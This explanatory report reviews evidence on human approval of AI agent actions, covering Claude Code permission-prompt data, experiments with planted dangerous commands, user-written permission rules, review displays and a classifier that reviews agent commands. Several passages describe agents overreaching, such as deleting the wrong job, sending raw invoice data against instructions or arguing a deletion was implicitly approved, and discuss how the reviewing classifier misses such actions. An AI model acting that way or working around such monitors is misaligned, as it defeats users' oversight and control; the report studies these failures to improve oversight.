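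Warning the same participants that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate didn't make them discount its advice. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can also reduce trust in correct advice. Warnings could therefore do more harm than good for the caseworkers, who already rejected more than a quarter of the correct suggestions. Showing the model's confidence may raise trust without improving accuracy, because people and models sometimes get the same cases wrong. Quoting the relevant rule beside a suggestion looks more promising because the reviewer can check it, but the researchers were still testing this.

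Making people think before they accept the advice has better support. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These are design features that interrupt quick agreement, for example by asking for the person's own answer first. In the experiment with cadets and civilians, everyone answered before seeing any advice, so that experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

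*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the Allegheny study, cites research in which automation bias fell when people were accountable to others for their decisions. The effect depends a lot on what they are accountable for, because an official who gets into trouble only for paying fraudulent claims has an incentive to refuse honest ones.

Requiring written reasons is a form of accountability, but none of these experiments tested it separately.

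### What a short test leaves out

A short test can't measure the fatigue that builds up when an official with a full caseload makes decisions for months, with a queue, a manager and sometimes a target. At the caseworkers' median pace of 37 seconds per question, 45 questions take less than half an hour, and the Joint Research Centre's participants made 12 choices. Even so, the caseworkers spent less time on each question as the test went on.

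In real work, people may also choose not to use the advice. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that after the Los Angeles test, caseworkers tried a chatbot in their jobs for 14 weeks and tended to use it less over time. A test that puts a suggestion beside every question can't measure whether people would keep using the tool.

Rare errors are the hardest to study in a short session. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a 45-question test would contain an error only about once in every 22 sessions. Researchers therefore plant far more errors than a good system would make, which may make participants suspicious. If people catch a smaller share of errors when a system is nearly always right, these tests will overstate how well reviewers would check a reliable system. Other features of the tests make reviewers look worse than they would be at work, where an official can look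 up a rule, telephone the claimant or ask a colleague.

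## Usage records and an experiment on approval prompts in coding agents

People who use Claude Code answer its permission prompts in their own projects, often for months, so their answers can provide some of the evidence missing from half-hour tests. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which means the refusal rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

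The change is a little odd, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. Users can save rules that let familiar commands through, which should leave less familiar ones at the prompt and make refusals more common. Fatigue could have made refusals less common, but so could a different mix of users or an agent that proposes fewer bad commands. Neither figure measures how many bad commands people catch, as the two reviewers with identical approval rates showed.

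Anthropic suspects that many users click through approval prompts by reflex. It contrasts this with the written plans Claude Code can present before it starts work, 39% of which users reject.

### How users escape the prompts

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as "python:*", which covers every command that runs a Python program. Such a rule is barely more restrictive, since a Python program can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can.

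Anthropic's wording is ambiguous. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, nearly half of active users had in effect switched off the approval gate for shell commands. If they are shares of only the users who had written a rule, about a quarter of active users had done so (48% of 49.5%).

A quarter of interactive sessions also started with the permission checks off. That isn't always careless, because the agent may be running in a container, an environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a ready-made container for running the agent unattended. The published figures don't show how many of the unchecked sessions ran in one.

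Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic data showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

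Watching may work well when an agent takes a wrong approach to a bug, because that takes minutes to unfold, but a deletion can be over in a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the reasons, though some of the corrections may have done that. Anthropic concedes that such supervision works only if users are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course.

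Records of this kind will be harder to interpret from now on. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions now start with a second AI model reviewing the agent's actions, so the people who still answer prompts will increasingly be those who chose to.

### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic planted a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts to measure how often people caught it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

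Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
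| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers were not much use as a backup. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. (That assumes the testers would have answered the same way. Someone who saw only the occasional prompt might be more alert.)

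People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it may reflect which testers got that far, since those who never read the prompts would reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

The 17% catch rate among testers who had answered few prompts is more worrying than the later 5%, because it means they approved about five in six commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so approval fatigue explains a fairly small part of the failure. The experiment didn't record why testers approved the commands. Some may never have read the prompts, and others may have read the command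 without understanding it or decided that it didn't matter.

### Would people do better at work?

The testers would probably have been at least somewhat more cautious on their own projects. Nothing of theirs was at risk, and approving a deletion in somebody else's test environment is not unreasonable. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is roughly where the testers were working.

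Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier than real work. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The planted command was also plainly dangerous, and it may have stood out because it had nothing to do with the agent's task. Real overreach can look much more natural, as when the agent that was told to cancel a job picked the one with the closest name.

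Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low score for people strengthened the case for automatic review. It published the experiment in the article that announced automatic review as the new default. The article doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers refused harmless ones. But even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about six in ten of them.

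Even a high catch rate at the prompt wouldn't protect sessions that have no prompts. If those sessions contain a quarter of all dangerous commands, a 13.6% catch rate at the prompt means that only about 10% of all dangerous commands are caught (0.75 × 13.6%).

Anthropic's August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. In March, Anthropic had written that automatic review was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic's advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured ordinary testers and can't show what a careful engineer with something to lose would catch. But the recommendation relies on such careful reviewers, and Anthropic hasn't reported their catch rate.

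### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which people did have something at stake. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

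Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Users chose between manual approval and automatic review, so this is not a randomised test. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval for work on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as the software did.

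Comparing only flagged sessions can also make the more harmful mode look safer. Suppose people run 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones. The safety systems flag 100 manual sessions, 6 of which contain serious harm, and 300 automatic sessions, 7 of which do. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is then 6% for manual and 2.3% for automatic, even though one more automatic session contained serious harm. Without session counts, Anthropic's percentages can't rule out a similar pattern.

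A person did not necessarily approve every harmful action in a manual session, because a saved rule such as "python:*" could have let it through without a prompt. The comparison is therefore about manual approval as people actually use it, shortcuts included. It is useful mainly because its weaknesses differ from those of the experiment. It covers real work rather than an artificial setting, but it lacks the experiment's control of giving both reviewers the same commands. The two results point in the same direction, though both come from the company that sells the product.

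### Approvals that people skipped or couldn't understand

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an independent study, examines 290 reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports the user had let actions through without looking at them, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must involve both.

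The second kind of failure can lead to the first. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed a dense line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed it with a tool called sed, and searched it for the result. The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" for that way of using sed. A reviewer who struggled to read that script would then get no prompt when the agent edited files with sed.

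Other products have shown users even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus asked users to allow an action without any context, so they more or less had to guess.

Skipped approvals appear in about 28% of the reports in the file study, more than twice as often as uninformative ones. Whether skipping is more dangerous depends on how much work people do with approvals off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with checks off, which is close to the 28%. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the match may be a coincidence, but it's a reason not to assume that skipping prompts causes more damage than answering them.

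Like welfare scandals, the reports are a skewed sample, since people have little reason to post about a prompt that worked. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe flaws or ways harm could happen.

### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

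About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A 97% approval rate could therefore include quite careful review of a few risky requests. But deadlines can make people less careful. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver, described testing and shipping the result without reading anything. Another pointed out that an agent loses its speed advantage if the user has to click something every ten seconds.

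Seven in ten of the practitioners said they pay close attention to permissions, which seems inconsistent with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%. The practitioners may be more careful than the testers, who were different people in a different setting. But people tend to overstate how closely they pay attention, and someone who approves by reflex may not notice doing it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

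Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Code review can't replace close review of actions, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because people who give agents more freedom see more go wrong, rather than because learning about accidents makes people careless. Still, the result suggests that telling developers about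 accidents won't fix the problem, much as warnings did little in the experiments with officials.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are side-by-side comparisons of old and new code, were somewhat more careful. They less often approved four of the seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The habit of inspecting diffs may carry over to other approvals, or these developers may be more careful in general, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

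### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users turn down plans 13 times as often as they turn down commands. They may read plans and ignore commands, but several other differences could produce the same gap.

Part of it probably comes from users rejecting plans to request changes rather than to refuse permission. The option for turning down a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change, as Anthropic explains. If users sent plans back 64 times before approving one for each of 100 tasks, they would have rejected 64 of 164 plans, or 39%, even though every task went ahead.

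A plan also contains more to object to than a single command. If users object to 3% of individual steps, and their objections to different steps are independent, they will object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16). People who judged plans and commands with equal care could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Plans may also be easier to judge than commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows best whether that matches the request. Judging a command requires knowledge of the shell and often of what is inside a script. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal the two most common problems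 before any work starts.

Timing could also matter. A plan arrives at a natural pause, while dozens of permission prompts interrupt other work. People who ask for a plan may be more careful or have harder tasks. But these differences can't easily explain everything, since Wu and colleagues found that the same developers reviewed code closely and approved actions without much thought.

Only the first of these differences is visible in the product, and nobody knows how much of the gap it explains. Anthropic's records can't separate the others. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning users to see the same dangerous step in either a plan or a permission prompt. Until someone runs that experiment, the 39% is evidence that people send plans back, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one.

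People may also revise the details of a plan while accepting the agent's main choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. At four points they chose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip had determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

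In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin also report that more than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both methods were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a harmful plan. But if an analyst had sent a plan back twice to fix details, a usage log would have counted two rejections, even if the agent had made every important choice.

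## Trials of other ways to approve agent actions

Instead of asking for approval of every action, developers can let users set rules beforehand, show reviewers more information, or have software do some of the reviewing. A survey by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that the commercial products often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions they can see little of. Researchers and companies have tested several alternatives, mostly on a small scale.

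### Rules that people write in advance

A user could set an agent's permissions once, before it starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

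Some participants approved or refused each action individually, and others saw only the actions an AI model had picked out. The rest began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model filtered the actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
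| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rule-writers stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also did worse than the people with the model filter, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

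Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The participants who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules stopped 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

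The 67% and 40% approval rates aren't quite comparable, because people who chose "never" no longer saw the prompts that rule covered, and they may have been the strictest. But this can't explain the overall result, which counts everything the "never" rules stopped. Nearly all of the gap came from the rule-writers refusing a smaller share of the prompts they saw. If they had refused prompts as often as the people who were asked about every action, they would have stopped about 150 of the 245, or 61%.

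Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so we don't know why the rule-writers approved so much. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like a precaution, and they relaxed afterwards. They didn't notice any loss of protection, since participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any required work. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose that rule. The others couldn't have known this in advance, and it was reasonable to keep the option of approving such actions. But rule-writers sometimes approved actions they had meant to rule out. Their "ask" rules prompted them about 56 overreaching actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never be allowed to take, and they approved 24 of them.

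Some approvals of "overreach" were probably sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but which seems harmless. Excluding that action, these reviewers approved 32% of the overreach they saw, and the rule-writers approved 61%.

Even the rule-writers did much better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of whom refused a dangerous command. But the tasks were very different, because Yan's participants read descriptions in ordinary language, such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and more than a third of the proposed actions were overreach. The participants who reviewed each action approved 94% of the required ones, so they weren't just refusing everything. This suggests people can judge an agent's actions fairly well when they understand them. However,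 the session took only about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake.

A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to which action. Yan built a program that does this from the descriptions of an agent's tools. Under a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The participants didn't face such errors, because Yan had set the categories by hand.

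### Displays that make errors easier to find

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help people check an agent's work by improving the information shown to them. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and leaves a long log of its steps with screenshots. Participants mainly judged finished answers instead of pending actions, but a reviewer at an approval gate has to spot the same kinds of mistake.

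Participants using the existing display missed many problems. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

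The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps to explain the flowchart's poor result, since a flowchart can show a sensible plan even if the agent carried it out badly.

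In the final study, participants used both the plain log and a new display that added a checklist, highlights and links. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements correct) with the log to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new display. Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

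They did find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few people, all of these differences are very uncertain. The higher confidence may have come partly from the checklist's green ticks, which also appeared when the agent's log wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

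*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports on an approval display that doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that. The recipient and file name look fine, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The paper's display quotes the user's original instruction and states that the file contains material from the raw rows, based on a separate program's record of what the agent did to each file.

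The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four displays and 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55%) | 10 of 120 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43%) | 12 of 120 | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (33%) | 15 of 120 | 39 s |
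| The same information, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24%) | 17 of 120 | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people information that the short description left out. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point harm. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved it in 7 of 30 cases with the organised display and 7 of 30 with the log.

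This fits the results from Magentic-UI, where the new display mostly rearranged information that was already in the plain log. Giving reviewers missing facts seems to raise the catch rate more reliably than rearranging facts they already have.

Better information also has drawbacks, which look smaller in a test where half the requests are malicious than they would at work. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 requests, of which only 10 were forbidden, the consequence display would help them stop about three more of the 10 than the short description would. They would also refuse about 58 more of the 990 legitimate requests and spend roughly nine hours on the whole set instead of four and a half.

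### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's automatic reviewer is a classifier, a model that sorts each proposed action into "block" or "allow". Anthropic described the original design in March 2026:

1. Some actions skip the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because a programmer can inspect and undo the edits later.
2. For most other actions, such as shell commands, the classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
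3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step. The action goes ahead if the classifier changes its mind.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task.

The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that the classifier missed from about 7% to 17%.

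If 10 of every 1,000 actions are overreach, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 84 actions and miss fewer than one of the 10. Both checks together would wrongly block about four and miss between one and two. Anthropic chose to use both, presumably because frequent wrongful blocks would lead users to switch the reviewer off.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It may also be too favourable, because Anthropic collected only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The company has since changed the model and the rules, so the current rate may differ. The catch rate in its later experiment with testers was similar, at 89%, but the commands in that experiment were meant to be obviously dangerous.

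The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could argue that a deletion was safe because the user had "implicitly approved it earlier", and the classifier might believe it. Cabinet ministers approved Robodebt based on a description by the officials who wanted it approved, and this design removes that weakness. The design also seems to work better. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. When the classifier saw only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

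Without the results, if the agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But if the agent wrote setup.py earlier in the session, the classifier can evaluate what the script does, which gives it an advantage over a person who sees only the command to run it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block on such an action has to name the specific danger, such as overwriting a particular branch.

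In Yan's study, the model that filtered actions flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three of the eleven required ones. But it passed the flagged actions to a person, and people approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking every flagged action would have prevented all the overreach, but the user would also have lost the three required actions.

### Who answers for a missed action

When a person approves a harmful action, the company that made the agent can cite that person's click, but there is no click to cite when a model approves the action. In Yan's study, the record would show the user's consent for 90% of the overreach that the rule-writers let through.

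Claude Code has two ways of avoiding permission prompts. A user who turns off the permission checks entirely first sees a warning and must accept responsibility for what follows. When automatic review comes on by default, the user gets a notice with a link to the documentation, which states that this mode "does not guarantee safety".

The user still chose the task and what the agent could access, and an employer can turn automatic review off or add rules. But Anthropic wrote the standard rules and decided how many misses to accept in return for fewer interruptions. It seems fair to expect the company to answer for misses that result from that choice, at least by publishing current miss rates, since users can hardly be expected to prevent errors in a check they can't see.

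Green objected that human oversight gives an agency an employee to blame. If a model reviews the agent's actions instead, the agency loses that scapegoat, but no one else becomes responsible. A second model's approval of a decision about a person also presumably wouldn't count as human involvement under data-protection law.

### Which actions still reach a person

Current products don't send every action to the same reviewer. Claude Code's automatic mode roughly works like this:

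| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading a file or editing one in the project folder | Usually goes ahead |
| Running a shell command or using the internet | The classifier usually decides |
| Anything the user or employer has marked "ask" | A person decides |
| Deleting the user's home folder or another critical location | A person decides, and no answer within two minutes means no |
| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier should always refuse |

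Anthropic calls the last category "hard denies". A user who wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. That can help when the classifier lacks context about the project, but the user then has to judge the agent's actions just when it has repeatedly tried something questionable.

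The two-minute limit is a sensible choice for deletions because the action stops if the user doesn't respond, so a user who is away loses some time but no files. Robodebt, by contrast, treated silence as permission to calculate a debt. Yan suggests that actions that are easy to undo could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels.

Magentic-UI asks for approval before actions it can't reverse, such as a payment, while OpenAI's browser agent Operator has a "watch mode" in which the user follows along and can take over. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested a similar mode on websites with deceptive designs, such as a box that is already ticked to share data. Supervised agents avoided more of these tricks, but not all of them. Supervision also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, so people can't easily combine watching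 an agent with other work.

The argument for asking only about risky actions is that people will look harder at a few prompts than at many. None of these trials tested that over a long period. In the closest evidence, Yan's study, the model cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and seven of those 10 were overreach, but people were no more likely to refuse them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the reduction could matter more over a working day. The prompts also described each action without explaining why the model had flagged it. The invoice experiment suggests that adding the user's original instructions might have helped.

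Software could also handle the clear cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. The program that tracked files in the invoice example can classify an action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. The researchers tested it with two agents on tasks that included planted instructions meant to mislead them. When the program blocked both forbidden and unknown actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

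That small loss depended on complete records. When some were missing, blocking every unknown action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to about 77%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes sending the unknown cases to a person with a statement of the missing evidence, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether people would decide them well.

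## What the evidence together requires of an approval gate

Most of the failed gates had some strengths. Some of Robodebt's compliance officers understood why averaging was wrong, but they couldn't change the rule. Australian officials often accepted job seekers' excuses, but the computer never let them decide whether to cancel a payment. Dutch officials had a family's file in front of them but didn't know why a model had picked it. A strength in one area did not make up for a gap in another, so a gate probably has to meet several conditions at once.

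Eight conditions follow from the evidence, though some have much better support than others:

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The approver has the power to refuse | Robodebt, court rulings, data-protection law | Strong |
| The screen offers a real choice | The unlawful cancellation of 964 Australian job seekers' payments | Strong |
| The approver sees the reasons and the underlying facts | The Dutch inquiries, experiments with officials and with agent prompts | Strong for facts, weak for explanations |
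| The proposer is not the only one to describe the proposal | Robodebt's Cabinet proposal, tests of Anthropic's automated reviewer | Moderate |
| The approver has enough time | Carrascalao's case, Polish interviews, an experiment with a coding agent | Strong that seconds are too few, weak on how many minutes are enough |
| The approver is competent | Britain's child benefit checks, data-protection law, the same coding experiment | Moderate |
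| Refusing brings no penalty | Polish override records, Robodebt's savings targets | Fairly weak |
| A record lets others measure the catch rate | Michigan's re-check, the Uber ruling | Strong that errors stay hidden without one |

### How good the support is

A person who can't refuse an action can't stop an error, so the need for a power to refuse hardly requires experimental evidence. The evidence that the screen must offer a real choice comes mainly from one Australian scheme, but the finding there was unusually direct. The law allowed an outcome that the computer could not produce. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended annual training for staff in how to exercise discretion, which can help only once the system lets them exercise it.

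Experiments suggest that facts and explanations help approvers in different ways. Professionals who saw how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade still followed a biased AI. But in the experiment with invoice data, people approved fewer forbidden requests when they could also see the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. An explanation can tell approvers where to look, but they need facts to contradict the proposal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about bare risk scores, which leave the reviewer to either repeat the whole investigation or accept the score on authority.

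The case for a second description is good but incomplete. Ministers approved Robodebt on a misleading account, and Anthropic's automated reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. But that reviewer is a model, and none of the trials tested people with and without the agent's own account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds a reason to worry about the future. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper argues this from incentives and presents no evidence that it has already happened.

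*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on time and competence. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have fixed the remaining faults if they had spent five more minutes.

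Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. An approver therefore seems to need knowledge of the subject more than practice with the tool. Managers also cannot rely on approvers to judge whether they had enough time and skill, because in 79% of the failures the participant was confident that the code met the requirements.

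The rule against penalties for refusing has the weakest support. Polish counsellors had to justify every override and made very few, but they also had only minutes per interview, and no experiment has varied the penalty alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. That seems right even on the present evidence, because it has little downside and a target that rewards approvals can only push reviewers towards approving.

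Record-keeping is the condition organisations most often neglect. Michigan discovered tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings only by deciding the cases again, and Uber lost to three drivers because it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed. Yet only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit what their agents do. A log of the reviewer's clicks isn't enough. In the hidden-fault experiment, participants who fixed the fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a manager who measured activity might have thought the better reviewers were idle.

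### Why people stopped 14% in one study and 60% in another

The two best-known catch rates for agent approvals differ widely. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the people in Yan's study who had to approve each action stopped 59.6% of overreach.

| | Anthropic's test | Yan's study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
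| Main activity | A coding study | Supervising the assistant |
| Wording | A command | Plain language |
| Bad proposals | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Length | More than 50 prompts in some sessions | 18 prompts, about 11 minutes in all |
| Real stakes | None | None |
| Stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Session length explains only roughly 3 points of the 46-percentage-point gap between the studies, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

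Stakes can't explain the gap because neither group had anything to lose. Real stakes wouldn't necessarily make both groups do better. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

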